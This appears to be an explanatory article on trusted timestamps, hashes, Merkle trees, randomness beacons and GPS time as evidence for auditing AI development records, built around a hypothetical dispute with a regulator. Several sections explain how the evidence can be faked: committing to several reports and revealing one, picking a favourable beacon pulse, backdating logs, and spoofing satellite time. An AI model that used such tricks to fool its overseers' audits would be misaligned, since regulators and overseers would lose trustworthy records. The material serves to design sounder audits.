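# Trusted timestamping and location proofs as infrastructure for auditing AI systems

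## What an after-the-fact audit needs a record to prove

A trusted timestamp is evidence, from a party other than a record's owner, that the record existed no later than a stated time. A location proof is evidence that a device was in or near a stated place at a stated time. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) took up the problem of dating digital documents partly for inventors who needed to show when they had first written an idea down. Dating records is now also useful for auditing artificial intelligence (AI) systems. According to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), when an AI system causes harm, the organisation behind it often cannot reconstruct which version was live, which data influenced it or who approved its release.

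### One dispute, seven claims

Suppose a developer says it tested a model on 3 March in a data centre in Norway and released the same model on 10 March. A year later, a regulator doubts this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building verification into AI hardware, includes a similar claim among those worth verifying, namely that a deployed model has passed the checks required by a rule.

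In a training run, computers adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, by working through a large body of data. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular points in training. An evaluation tests a model on a chosen set of tasks to measure what it can do or how it behaves. Deployment means putting a model into service, together with its standing instructions, filters and settings. The phrase "the same model" is ambiguous because the weights on 10 March may match the weights on 3 March exactly while the settings differ, and the settings can change how the system behaves.

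The developer's statement contains seven claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

| Claim | In the Norway dispute | How it could fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The test report is unaltered | Somebody raised a score last month |
| Date | The report existed by the stated date | Somebody wrote it in December and typed in a March date |
| Order | The test came before the release | Both took place in March, the release first |
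| Place | The machine stood in Norway | The test ran properly, in another country |
| Program | The machine ran the stated test on the stated model | A different model took the test |
| Truth | The report describes what happened | The report is original and prompt, and its scores are wrong |
| Completeness | The record omits nothing relevant | The same model failed nine earlier tests that nobody recorded |

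A timestamp sets a latest possible date for a document's creation but no earliest one. Any amount of time can pass between writing a document and stamping it, so Haber and Stornetta treat a timestamp only as evidence that nobody back-dated the document. Suppose the regulator has good evidence that the test report existed by 4 March and the release notice by 10 March. The release could still have come first, on 1 March, if the developer stamped the notice late. To support the claim about order, the regulator also needs evidence of the earliest date on which the release could have happened.

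Truth and completeness are even harder to prove. No calculation on a file can show that its author measured the right thing. Completeness also covers events that may have left no file, and proving it remains an unsolved problem.

### Who might lie or fail

The developer has the most obvious motive to falsify records, and usually the most power to do so, because it writes them and can revise them all together. An employee who skipped the test on 3 March and wrote it up on 12 March has deceived the developer too, and the developer then unknowingly gives the regulator a false statement. If the developer rents its machines, the cloud provider controls the hardware and could run the job in another country while billing it as run in Norway. A log operator, who keeps the record on the developer's behalf, could drop an entry as a favour to a client. An outside intruder may edit records to hide a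 break-in, or destroy them.

These parties can also collude. Haber and Stornetta call this the fundamental problem with handing documents to a timestamping service, because nothing in the simple version prevents the service from helping a client claim a false date.

A design's value depends heavily on which of these people it guards against. One classic approach to secure logging assumes that the machine keeping the log is trustworthy until an attacker takes it over, and tries to protect the entries made before then. This suits a company worried about intruders but does little for a regulator who suspects the company. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, instead treat the log's keeper as untrusted from the first entry. They expect insiders with high-level access who may act without logging anything or rewrite the history afterwards. Their design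 still requires that the software submit events correctly and that at least one auditor be incorruptible.

Every design rests on assumptions, though not all of them are stated. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for spot-checking training runs, states that it assumes an honest majority on the checking committee, an honestly calibrated pass/fail threshold, and a provider that keeps its evidence available. A reader who rejects any of these assumptions should discount the result.

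### Why an ordinary server log does not settle the dispute

The developer will probably first offer the regulator a server log, a file in which a computer records events as they occur. Engineers use logs to diagnose faults, and companies use them to investigate break-ins, but a log is less reliable as evidence when its owner is the one under suspicion.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* described the weaknesses of log timestamps in 2006. Its replacement was still in draft in March 2026, according to NIST's *Log Management* page. Each machine typically stamps its entries from its own internal clock, so a wrong clock produces wrong timestamps. In the guide's example, two machines' logs put event A 45 seconds before event B when A actually happened two minutes after B. Such errors can happen without any dishonesty, but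 a machine's owner can also set the clock deliberately to get a particular date.

Integrity is also a problem, because people can alter or destroy a poorly secured log. Many rootkits (software that hides an attacker's presence on a machine) remove the evidence of their own installation. The machine's owner already has legitimate access and doesn't need such software. Deletion sometimes leaves a trace. NIST's sample entry from a Windows security log, for example, records that a named user had cleared the audit log. But such an entry doesn't show what the user deleted, and it is stored on the same machine, where it can be altered or deleted too.

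A log may carry a location label such as "Norway-2", but an administrator typed that label, so it doesn't prove where the machine was. Similarly, any program can print a line stating that the evaluation of a certain model has begun. Even honestly managed logs are incomplete, because administrators choose which events to log, and many logs overwrite their oldest entries once they reach a size limit. NIST advises looking at other logs when one machine is suspect, which is sensible after a break-in but of little use to a regulator when the other logs belong to the same developer.

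The owner of records can forge them, as an English court found in the case of Craig Wright. Wright claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin, and the Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA) took him to court over it. After a six-week trial, the judge declared that Wright was not Satoshi and found forgery "on a grand scale" (Wortley, 2024, *COPA v Wright*). The High Court's *COPA v Wright Identity Issue Judgment Appendix* (2024) describes each forgery. Wright relied on a copy of a hard drive that he dated to 31 October 2007. A forensic expert found 71 documents on it whose timestamps were consistent with somebody copying them in while the computer's clock was set back to that day. Experts for both sides agreed that somebody had edited the drive's contents in September 2023.

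Wright did not deny that many of the files looked modified, but he blamed a hacker. The judge rejected this and found that Wright had planted the documents himself. The developer in the Norway dispute could also blame a hacker, because nobody can tell from an editable log alone whether its owner or an intruder using the owner's access changed it.

Carelessness helped expose the forgeries. The drive still held an earlier, deleted version of some documents, along with internal entries dated September 2023. Firmer evidence came from Overleaf, an online editing service that Wright did not control. He had put forward a file in his Overleaf account as the source text of the original Bitcoin paper. Overleaf's records showed that he had created the file, blank, on 19 November 2023 and had edited it at least 211 times by 1 December. He handed those records over only after a further application to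 the High Court. They existed by luck, since nobody had set them up as evidence, and a regulator would want something more dependable.

### Hashes, signatures, commitments and Merkle trees

Paper records gave investigators more evidence than digital files do. Haber and Stornetta describe the laboratory notebook, with its numbered, sewn-in pages, no blanks, and perhaps a notary's stamp. The notebook is credible because tampering leaves marks on the paper and an independent person has seen the page. A digital file can be changed without leaving any mark on the disk. The tools that follow substitute for those marks. Only the commitment and the Merkle tree begin to involve an independent person, and only if somebody publishes the result or hands it over.

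A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and any change to the file changes the fingerprint. In the definition that Haber and Stornetta use, a hash function turns data of any length into a string of fixed length. It must be easy to compute, and it must be infeasible to find a collision, which is a pair of different inputs with the same hash. Collisions must exist because there are more possible files than fingerprints, so security depends entirely on the difficulty of finding one.

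Finding two records with the same fingerprint can become easier when researchers discover better attacks. For a good function with 160-bit fingerprints, the search should take about 2^80 operations. In the mid-2000s, a researcher named Wang found an attack on SHA-1, then a widely used 160-bit function, that takes about 2^63 operations, some 130,000 times fewer. NIST accepted the result and noted that it mainly threatened signatures and timestamping. Haber and Stornetta had already explained that when a function is broken, every timestamp that relies on it comes into question at once, whereas a payment that a bank authenticated before the break is still valid.

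In the Norway dispute, the regulator can hash the released file and compare the result with the hash of the checkpoint that the developer says it tested, if the regulator holds that hash. This comparison establishes whether the two files are identical, but not whether the machine in Norway ever loaded that checkpoint.

A digital signature lets anyone check who approved a piece of data and whether it has changed since. The signer makes the signature with a secret key and publishes a matching public key that others use to check it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) has a developer sign claims about a training run (its data, code, settings, and start and end times) and tie them to the hash of the resulting model file, so that anyone who downloads the model can confirm that the claims belong to that exact file. But a signature doesn't prove who used the key, when they signed, or whether the claims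 are true. Someone who steals the key can sign with it, and the developer can sign a false report or date today's report last March.

Records that must hold up for years also need a plan for when their signature schemes weaken. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* (2026) describes an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a candidate for future signature standards. One of the company's researchers developed the attack with its model Mythos Preview. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the two companies confirmed that their researchers had found the weaknesses behind a warning from the US National Security Agency. NIST's post-quantum standards, which it designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

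A commitment is a published value that fixes hidden data, so that its owner can reveal the data later and others can check it against the commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) writes this as com ← Commit(m; ρ), where m is the hidden message and ρ is a random number. The commitment must be hiding, meaning that com reveals nothing about m, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open the same com to two different messages. The random number is needed for hiding. If the developer hashed only the word "pass" or "fail" and published the hash, anyone could hash both words and see which one matched.

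Commitments should appeal to AI developers because they bind a developer to a model without revealing it. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing AI services, the provider publishes a hash commitment to its model at deployment and keeps the model private. But a developer could commit to ten different test reports on 3 March and later reveal only the flattering one. Cryptography cannot prevent this, and the regulator would be misled even though each commitment was sound.

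A Merkle tree is a tree of hashes whose single top value, the root, fixes every item beneath it. A small one can be worked out by hand with a toy hash that offers no security. In this example, four files from the dispute have the hashes 12 (the checkpoint), 45 (the test questions), 70 (the test results) and 32 (the release notice). The toy hash joins two hashes by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 5, adding the products, and taking the remainder after division by 97.

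- Checkpoint and questions: 3 × 12 + 5 × 45 = 261, remainder 67.
- Results and release notice: 3 × 70 + 5 × 32 = 370, remainder 79.
- Root: 3 × 67 + 5 × 79 = 596, remainder 14.

Now suppose somebody alters the test results to make them look better, and the hash of that file becomes 71. The right-hand pair then gives 3 × 71 + 5 × 32 = 373, remainder 82. This changes the root as well, to 29, the remainder from 3 × 67 + 5 × 82 = 611.

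The tree also lets the developer show one file and withhold the rest. Suppose the regulator already holds the root, 14, and asks for the test results. The developer hands over that file and two numbers, 32 and 67. The regulator hashes the file to get 70, joins 70 with 32 to get 79, and joins 67 with 79 to get 14. This matches the root, so the regulator knows the file was in the tree without having seen the checkpoint, the questions or the notice. Doubling the number of files adds only one number to the proof, so proofs stay small even for large logs. In a log of 80 million events, a proof from Crosby and Wallach's prototype takes up about 3 kilobytes.

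If the only copy of the 14 sits on the developer's server, the developer can alter the results, recompute 71, 82 and 29, delete the 14 and present 29 as the root from March, and every sum will still be correct. The regulator can catch the change only if somebody outside the developer's control has held the 14 since March. Engineers use the term anchoring for placing a hash of a record in an outside system that the record's owner cannot rewrite.

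## How trusted timestamps work

The simplest outside party to involve is a time-stamping authority, a service that signs a hash together with the time it received the hash. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), known as RFC 3161, defines the usual format for the exchange.

### A signed timestamp, step by step

Suppose the developer in the Norway dispute finishes its test report on the afternoon of 3 March. Its software hashes the report and sends the authority the hash and the name of the hash function. It usually also sends a nonce, a large random number that it will not use again. The authority never sees the report, and the request does not name the developer. RFC 3161 allows the authority to check only that the hash has the right length for the named function. The authority should refuse the request if it knows the function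 is weak.

The authority replies with a token that contains the same hash and nonce, a serial number that the authority never reuses, the policy it follows, and the time in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The authority signs all of this with a key reserved for timestamps. The standard requires it to get the time from a trustworthy source, such as satellite signals or network time servers, but does not specify which.

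A token can also state how accurate its time is. If the stated time is 14:42:10 and the accuracy is one second, the authority made the token between 14:42:09 and 14:42:11. The stated times of two tokens show which came first only if they differ by more than the sum of the two accuracies, so two such tokens with times one second apart could have been made in either order. An authority can set a flag in its tokens to guarantee that sorting them by time always gives the correct order.

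The developer's software should check the token immediately, while it can still request another. It confirms that the token has the correct hash, hash function and authority, a valid signature, and the same nonce the software sent. Without a nonce or a reliable local clock, the software could accept an old token that somebody had intercepted and replayed for the same hash.

To check the timestamp a year later, the regulator needs the report, the token and the authority's certificate, which is a statement signed by another body that ties the authority's name to its public key. The regulator hashes the report, compares the result with the hash in the token, and checks the token's signature. It also checks that the certificate was valid at the stated time and that nobody has since revoked (cancelled) it because of a stolen key. The authority does not need to have kept any copies.

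Timestamps also help with digital signatures, which have no reliable date. Suppose a thief steals the developer's signing key in June and the developer has its certificate revoked. Every signature made with that key now looks doubtful, since the thief could have made it. But if an authority stamped the signature on the test report in March, the regulator can see that the signature was made before the revocation. Adams and colleagues advise stamping a signature within minutes or hours of making it.

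### If the authority lies or loses its key

A token with a false time looks like a token with a true one, so the regulator relies on the authority's honesty and on whatever supervision enforces it.

A stolen key does more damage than a single false timestamp because the thief can issue tokens bearing any date, including dates before the theft. Nobody can then trust any token signed with that key, so the authority's honest clients lose their evidence too. Adams and colleagues mention two precautions. The authority can keep a record of every token it issues, which may help separate genuine tokens from forgeries, or the client can obtain tokens from two authorities. Using two authorities also means that a developer who wants a false date has to corrupt both.

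An authority that simply retires a key also revokes the certificate, and it should state the reason. If it does, tokens issued before the revocation stay valid. If it omits the reason, even through a clerical error, verifiers must treat every token signed with that key as invalid, which can include years of timestamps.

### Linked timestamps

Haber and Stornetta wanted a service that could not issue a false timestamp even if it tried. In their 1991 design, each timestamp depends on the ones around it. The certificate for the nth request is

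Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ, Lₙ), where Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁)).

Here t is the time, id identifies the client, y is the hash of the client's document and H is a hash function. The linking information, L, contains the previous request's time, client ID and document hash, plus a hash of that request's linking information. If the test report is request 501, its certificate includes the details of request 500 and a hash that would change if any earlier request were altered. Once request 502 arrives, the service tells the developer which client sent it.

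A regulator who doubts the March date can ask client 502 for its certificate, which must contain the hash of the test report. The regulator can then check client 503 and later clients, or work backwards from client 500, until it is satisfied. The service cannot give a document a future date, because it would need hashes from requests that have not arrived. It also cannot backdate a December report to March, because other clients already hold the March certificates, which do not contain the new hash.

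The one fraud still possible is for the service and a client to invent a run of fake neighbours so long that the regulator gives up checking before reaching the end. The scheme also depends on clients keeping their certificates, although Haber and Stornetta describe a variant that links each request to several neighbours, so that the regulator needs to find only one who kept a certificate. Because the chain places a document only between its neighbours, it dates documents less precisely when there are few requests.

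They also proposed a version with no central service. A public formula uses the document's hash to pick k other users, and each of them signs the hash together with the time. Someone who wants a false timestamp has to keep altering the document until the formula picks only accomplices. If half of all users were willing to lie, each attempt would succeed with probability 1/2^k, so with 80 signers, cheating would take about 2^80 attempts on average. The scheme is hard to use in practice because dozens of users have to respond promptly to every timestamp request.

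### Trees and newspapers

Checking a timestamp by following a chain can take N steps if only one in every N documents has a certificate that everyone trusts. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) replaced the chain with a Merkle tree. The service collects the hashes that arrive in each period, computes the root and publishes it. Each client keeps the hashes that connect its document to the root, 20 of them for a million documents.

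Bayer and colleagues suggested printing each day's root in a newspaper advertisement, which would end up on library microfilm. Anybody who wanted to change the root later would have to change the copies in many libraries. In *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, Haber and Stornetta write that the scheme's security depends on one-way hash functions and the reliable availability of certain hash values. Library copies are a good way to keep those values available. The company Surety has run a service based on these ideas since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), which includes 2018 photographs of Haber with the then-current hash circled in *The New York Times*.

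A newspaper fixes the date only to the day. May (1994) quotes a message, apparently from the inventors, that describes a plan to close a tree more than once a minute and make the roots widely available, so that anyone who kept them could date documents more precisely.

A chain is still better than a tree at showing the exact sequence of entries, as in a laboratory notebook. Bayer and colleagues therefore imagined a company chaining its own records and sending only the final value for each period to an outside service that builds trees.

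### Anchoring in Bitcoin

Bitcoin, a digital currency, can replace the newspaper. Computers around the world hold copies of its ledger, which grows by one block of transactions about every ten minutes. Machines called miners compete to add blocks, and winning takes a great deal of computation. Each block has a short header containing the hash of the previous block, the root of a Merkle tree of the block's transactions, and a time. Anyone altering an old block would have to redo the computation for that block and every block since.

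OpenTimestamps is free software that uses the Bitcoin ledger for timestamps. According to its developer, Peter Todd, the user's software sends a hash to a public server, which combines all the hashes it receives within a second into a Merkle tree. That server passes the root to a second kind of server, called a calendar, whose operator promises to include it in a Bitcoin transaction within a reasonable time. The finished proof is a list of operations, such as joining a value and hashing the result, that leads from the user's file through the trees to a block header. The verifier repeats the operations and checks that they end at a header in the real Bitcoin ledger.

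A dishonest server can lose such a proof but cannot forge one, because the verifier relies only on the ledger. The user gets a preliminary timestamp in about a second, but the Bitcoin confirmation takes a few hours. Until the user downloads the complete proof, the timestamp depends on the calendar staying online, so the software uses two calendars by default. The method scales well because one transaction can hold the root of a tree of any size. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reported that Todd used it to timestamp all 750 million files in the Internet Archive, a digital library.

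A Bitcoin timestamp is less precise than an authority's. The miner who makes a block also sets its time, within two limits that Lopp describes in *Bitcoin Timestamp Security*. The time must be later than the median of the previous 11 blocks' times and less than two hours ahead of the clock on the computer checking the block. Checking computers used to adjust their clocks towards those of their peers, but since version 27.0 of Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, each uses its own system clock.

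Suppose a miner finishes a block at 12:00 and the previous 11 blocks carry times from 10:10 to 11:50 at ten-minute intervals. Their median is 11:00, so the new block can carry any time after 11:00 and before 14:00. A block's time doesn't have to be later than the previous block's, so the timestamps of neighbouring blocks can be out of order.

A block time that is too late does little harm, because it only weakens the developer's evidence. A time that is too early is worse, because it makes a file look older than it is. A miner has to produce six of 11 consecutive blocks to pull the median back noticeably. Lopp estimates that a miner with 1% of the network's computing power would wait more than 43,000 years to do that. His formula gives only about 25 days for a miner with 10%, but the median would move back only by hours, and only temporarily.

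Miners with more than half of the computing power could hold Bitcoin's clock back for as long as they kept their majority. *Consensus Cleanup* (Poinsot and Corallo, 2024) proposes tighter limits on block times when the network resets its mining difficulty, mainly to stop miners from exploiting the clock to produce blocks faster. The change was not in force in July 2026, when *Implement BIP 54 (Consensus Cleanup) without mainnet activation* (darosior, 2026) offered code that applied the new rules only on a test network.

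Todd considers a block's time very likely to be accurate to within two or three hours and almost certain to be accurate to within a day. That is enough for the Norway dispute, where the test and the release were a week apart, but it would not show which of two events on the same afternoon came first.

### Showing that data is no older than a stated time

All of these methods show that a file existed by a certain time. Todd gives the example of an intruder breaking into a company's servers. Records timestamped before the break-in are safe from suspicion, but the intruder could have altered newer ones before timestamping them.

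Linking sets both an earliest and a latest possible time for the stamping. The earliest time comes from hashes in the certificate that nobody could have known before then. Haber and Stornetta noted that this earliest time applies to the document itself only if stamping is part of creating it. They imagined a telephone switch that could not connect a call without linking information from the previous one. A test report is different because its author can write it in January and stamp it in March.

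To show that a file is no older than a certain time, its author has to include something that nobody could have predicted before then. A randomness beacon publishes fresh random numbers, called pulses, on a fixed schedule. A prototype run by NIST publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. It numbers, dates and signs each pulse and includes the hash of the one before, so even NIST could not change an old pulse without detection. Nobody can guess 512 random bits, so a file that contains a pulse must be newer than the pulse.

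Here is how the two kinds of evidence fit together on 3 March, with all times in UTC:

- 14:00:00: the beacon publishes a pulse.
- 14:01: the developer copies the pulse into the test's settings and starts the test.
- 14:40: the test ends, and the software writes a report that includes the pulse.
- 14:42:10: a time-stamping authority stamps the report's hash, with an accuracy of one second.

If the beacon and the authority are both honest, somebody completed this exact file between 14:00:00 and 14:42:11. The window applies only to the file, so the developer could have run the test in February, kept the scores, and pasted in the pulse on 3 March.

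The evidence is stronger when the pulse affects the work itself. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) describes using a beacon to prove that a computation could not have started before a given time, and to sample at random, such as when choosing which polling places to audit after an election. If the pulse chose the test questions from a large pool, the developer could not have known the selection before 14:00. But the developer could still have had the model answer the whole pool in February, then looked up its saved answers to the chosen questions.

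A pulse also helps establish whether a test came before a release. Suppose the release notice includes a pulse from 09:00 on 10 March. The notice must have been completed after that time, and therefore after a test report that an authority stamped on 3 March. But the developer could still have released the model on 1 March without a notice.

The beacon's operator could also cheat by generating pulses in advance and leaking them. The design by Kelsey and colleagues addresses this by having the beacon occasionally mix in unpredictable outside values. Each pulse also commits the beacon to part of the next one, so users can safely combine several beacons and get a sound result if at least one is operated honestly. The design was still a draft when NIST last updated its project page, *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, in February 2025.

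Other beacons spread the trust among several operators from the start. Cloudflare describes drand as linked servers that produce each random value together. The League of Entropy has run such a beacon, quicknet, since 2023, according to drand's *Verifying the `quicknet` beacons on Ethereum* (2025). Quicknet publishes a new value every three seconds (drand, 2023). The University of Colorado's beacon takes its numbers from quantum measurements, and *Traceable random numbers from a non-local quantum advantage* describes how intertwined hash chains let outsiders trace each number back to its source. According to NIST, the intertwining also works as a timestamp.

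### Stamping several versions and revealing one

A developer can timestamp ten conflicting test reports, just as it can commit to all ten, and later choose which one to show the regulator. If it puts the 14:00 beacon pulse in all ten on 3 March and has them stamped by 14:43, whichever report it shows a year later will have a matching hash, a valid signature and a correct time window.

The authority cannot prevent this because it receives only ten hashes that look like random numbers, and RFC 3161 forbids it to examine them or to record in its tokens who asked. The rules that keep the developer's documents private also hide it. With OpenTimestamps, the developer can commit this fraud for free.

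A user can similarly manipulate the result if they can choose a beacon pulse after it is published. For example, a developer that uses pulses to select test questions could try one pulse after another until it got an easy set. Kelsey and colleagues advise publishing the choice of pulse in advance. Failing that, they advise using the pulse from noon UTC, preferably on the first day of the month, and explaining any exception.

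The fraud requires foresight. Todd discusses a colleague who wrote one thing in a chat last year and now claims to have written another. A timestamped chat log is weak evidence if its owner could have known at the time that the sentence would matter, because the owner could have stamped two conflicting logs. Haber and Stornetta similarly note that if a company routinely stamps all its documents, it is too late to change them by the time the company learns which ones are incriminating and what they should have contained.

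A timestamp is therefore stronger evidence for some AI records than for others. If a model causes a kind of harm that nobody had imagined in March, the developer would have found it hard to fake routine March records about the relevant behaviour in advance. The result of a safety test with a known pass mark is much easier to fake, because the developer knows on the day of the test which score it will want to show. For such records, the regulator needs a way to learn how many versions exist, such as a public log whose entries outsiders can count.

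### Keeping timestamps valid for years

A token's evidence weakens with age, as certificates expire, computers get faster and hash functions go the way of SHA-1.

The remedy is to stamp old evidence again before its protection fails. Suppose the test report has a timestamp from 2026. In 2034, while the 2026 method is still secure, the developer has the report and its timestamp stamped together by a newer method. If the old method breaks in 2036, the two remain good evidence, because the newer stamp shows that the original timestamp existed in 2034, when nobody could have forged it.

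Stamping the report together with C is essential because C contains only the report's hash. If the hash function breaks, a forger may be able to produce a different report with the same hash, and a renewed C would fit the forgery as well as the original. Haber and Stornetta proposed stamping C alone in 1991, and Bayer and colleagues corrected the mistake a year later.

RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007, specifies two ways for archives to renew timestamps. When only the signature or certificate is ageing, the archive hashes the old timestamp and has it stamped again, without accessing the documents. When the hash function is weakening, the archive must rehash every document with a stronger function, together with its earlier timestamps, and have the result stamped. This is easy for a test report, but a developer with years of checkpoints would have to read them all again, and could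 not renew the evidence for files it had deleted. Archives must also keep old lists of revoked certificates, because later verifiers need them to check the original timestamp.

The move to post-quantum signatures is the next large renewal. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out the secret key behind most of today's signatures from the public key. An attacker could then sign tokens with any past date, as if they had stolen the keys of every affected authority. Archives therefore have to renew their old tokens before such a machine exists. NIST published two post-quantum signature standards, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, in August 2024, and authorities can adopt them without changing how timestamps work. The tokens will be larger, since the shortest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common current type.

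Quantum computers threaten hash functions much less than they threaten signatures. Haber and Stornetta noted that linking fixes the order of requests whether or not the service signs anything. A root published in a newspaper and an OpenTimestamps proof also work without the service's signature. Such evidence should outlast today's signed tokens, as long as the hash functions remain secure.

### Timestamps in court

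In the 1994 exchange that May posted, neither correspondent knew of a court that had tested a digital timestamp. Under Article 41 of the eIDAS regulation, the European Union's law on electronic identification and trust services, a "qualified" timestamp is now presumed to show the correct date and time, and the data bound to them is presumed intact, so anyone who disputes the date has to bring evidence against it. Every member state must recognise a qualified timestamp from any other, and Norway applies the regulation as a member of the European Economic Area.

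A qualified timestamp must come from a provider that a national supervisor has approved. Under Article 42, it must also use an accurate time source linked to UTC and bind the time to the data in a way that reasonably rules out undetected changes. An OpenTimestamps proof does not qualify because no approved provider issues it. A court cannot refuse to admit the proof merely because it is electronic or unqualified, but the developer would have to persuade the court that the date is right.

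The US Federal Rules of Evidence take a narrower approach. Since December 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a party authenticate a record generated by an electronic system with a qualified person's written certificate that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) does the same for data copied from a device or file if a process of digital identification confirms the copy. According to the drafting committee's notes, this is ordinarily done by comparing hashes. Under both rules, the party doesn't have to call a live witness if it gives the other side notice and a fair chance to object.

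Neither rule creates a presumption about dates, and an opponent can still argue that the contents are false or inadmissible on other grounds. A matching hash under Rule 902(14) shows that the copy in court is the same as the original. An exact copy of Craig Wright's hard drive would have passed that test even though the drive contained false dates.

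## Satellite and network time, and how false signals corrupt them

A timestamp can be no more accurate than the clock it comes from. Time-stamping authorities, randomness beacons and ordinary servers usually get the time from navigation satellites, directly or through other computers. Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) include the American GPS, the European Union's Galileo and Russia's GLONASS. Most people use them to find positions, but a receiver cannot work out its position without also working out the time.

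### How a receiver finds its position and the time

Each satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts a repeating code, along with a navigation message that gives the time and the satellite's orbit. The receiver notes when the code arrives, subtracts the time at which the satellite sent it, and multiplies the difference by the speed of light, c, to get a distance. But the receiver's own clock is cheap, and if it runs ahead, every signal seems to have taken too long. Engineers therefore call the result a pseudorange. For satellite i it is

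ρᵢ = √((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + c·b + εᵢ.

Here (x, y, z) is the receiver's position, (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is the satellite's position, b is how far the receiver's clock is ahead, and εᵢ covers smaller errors such as atmospheric delay. The navigation message gives the satellite's position, so the four unknowns are x, y, z and b. Each satellite supplies one equation, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. With more than four, it can also detect a measurement that does not fit the others.

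Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a clock error of one microsecond adds about 300 metres to every pseudorange.

In one dimension, two transmitters are enough to find both a receiver's position and its clock error. Suppose they stand at the two ends of a straight road 30 km long. A receiver 12 km from the left end has a clock that is 10 microseconds fast, which adds 3 km to each measurement, so it measures 15 km to the left end and 21 km to the right. These add up to 36 km, which is 6 km more than the length of the road. The clock error affects both measurements equally, so it must account for 3 km of each. Subtracting 3 km from the left measurement puts the receiver 12 km from the left end, and the 3 km error means its clock is 10 microseconds fast.

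Suppose somebody delays both signals by a further 10 microseconds. The measurements become 18 km and 24 km, and the excess is 12 km. The receiver still places itself at 12 km, but it now calculates that its clock is 20 microseconds fast. Correcting for this leaves the clock 10 microseconds slow. A receiver can therefore have the right position and the wrong time, so an auditor cannot use one to confirm the other.

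Timestamps can also be wrong without an attacker. GPS time does not include leap seconds, so it is 18 seconds ahead of UTC. The satellites broadcast the difference, but software that fails to apply it will stamp every record 18 seconds ahead. The older GPS message also uses a week counter that restarts every 1,024 weeks. When it last restarted, in April 2019, some old receivers reported dates almost 20 years in the past.

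### Jamming, replay and spoofing

Satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, which makes them easy to disrupt. Jamming covers them with noise, so the receiver cannot compute a time or position. Replay, also called meaconing, is recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them at another time or place. Spoofing is sending false signals so that a receiver computes the wrong time or position.

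*GPS Signal Monitoring Report* (Osman, Cooper and Albright, 2026) compares a jammer to a robber who cuts a security camera's feed, leaving the guard looking at static, and a spoofer to one who swaps in footage from another time, so that the guard sees nothing wrong. For an auditor, jamming leaves a visible gap in the record, while spoofing leaves a false date that looks like any other.

Osman and colleagues treat replay as a form of spoofing, but the difference matters for defences because a replayed signal is a copy of a real one. *GNSS Spoofing Detection*, an older survey, warned that replay, also called meaconing, could threaten even military receivers that use encrypted signals.

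Researchers showed that spoofing was practical well before it became common. In *Assessing the Spoofing Threat*, Humphreys, Ledvina and colleagues (2008) built a portable spoofer to learn how hard it was to deceive a civilian receiver and to develop defences. A follow-up article in GPS World reported that an improved version had deceived every civil GPS receiver tested in the team's laboratory.

In 2011, Tippenhauer, Pöpper and colleagues studied how precise an attacker's signals had to be and where they had to come from (*On the Requirements for Successful GPS Spoofing Attacks*). They found that an attacker can easily make any number of receivers report the same false location, but that producing false locations that preserve the correct distances between receivers is much harder. An owner with several receivers at known spacings can therefore detect many attacks by comparing their reported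 positions.

The best-known trial took place in June 2013 on the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht whose owners had invited Humphreys's team aboard for a voyage from Monaco to Rhodes. The team spoofed the ship's GPS about 30 miles off Italy, according to UT Austin. People on board could feel the yacht turn, but the electronic chart showed a straight line. UT Austin's *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013) reports that the yacht ended up on a parallel track hundreds of metres from the intended one, and Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course* reports that no alarm sounded. The trial involved one ship with a cooperative crew, so it shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would succeed.

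### Interference with aircraft, ships and clocks

Interference is now routine in some regions. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, recorded 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024. A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month. The second figure is larger despite covering a much shorter period, so the two groups were evidently counting different things.

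GPS disruption continued in 2026. In June, BNN.LV's *GPS signāla traucējumi Latvijas gaisa telpā saglabājas augstā līmenī* (2026) reported hundreds of GPS disturbances in Latvian airspace. *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (Noëth, 2026) reported that a disruption on 9 November affected dozens of aircraft over and around the Netherlands. Jamming was suspected but not confirmed. *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* (Ryan, 2026) reported the US Government Accountability Office's finding that the Federal Aviation Administration does not continuously monitor for jamming that affects aviation communications.

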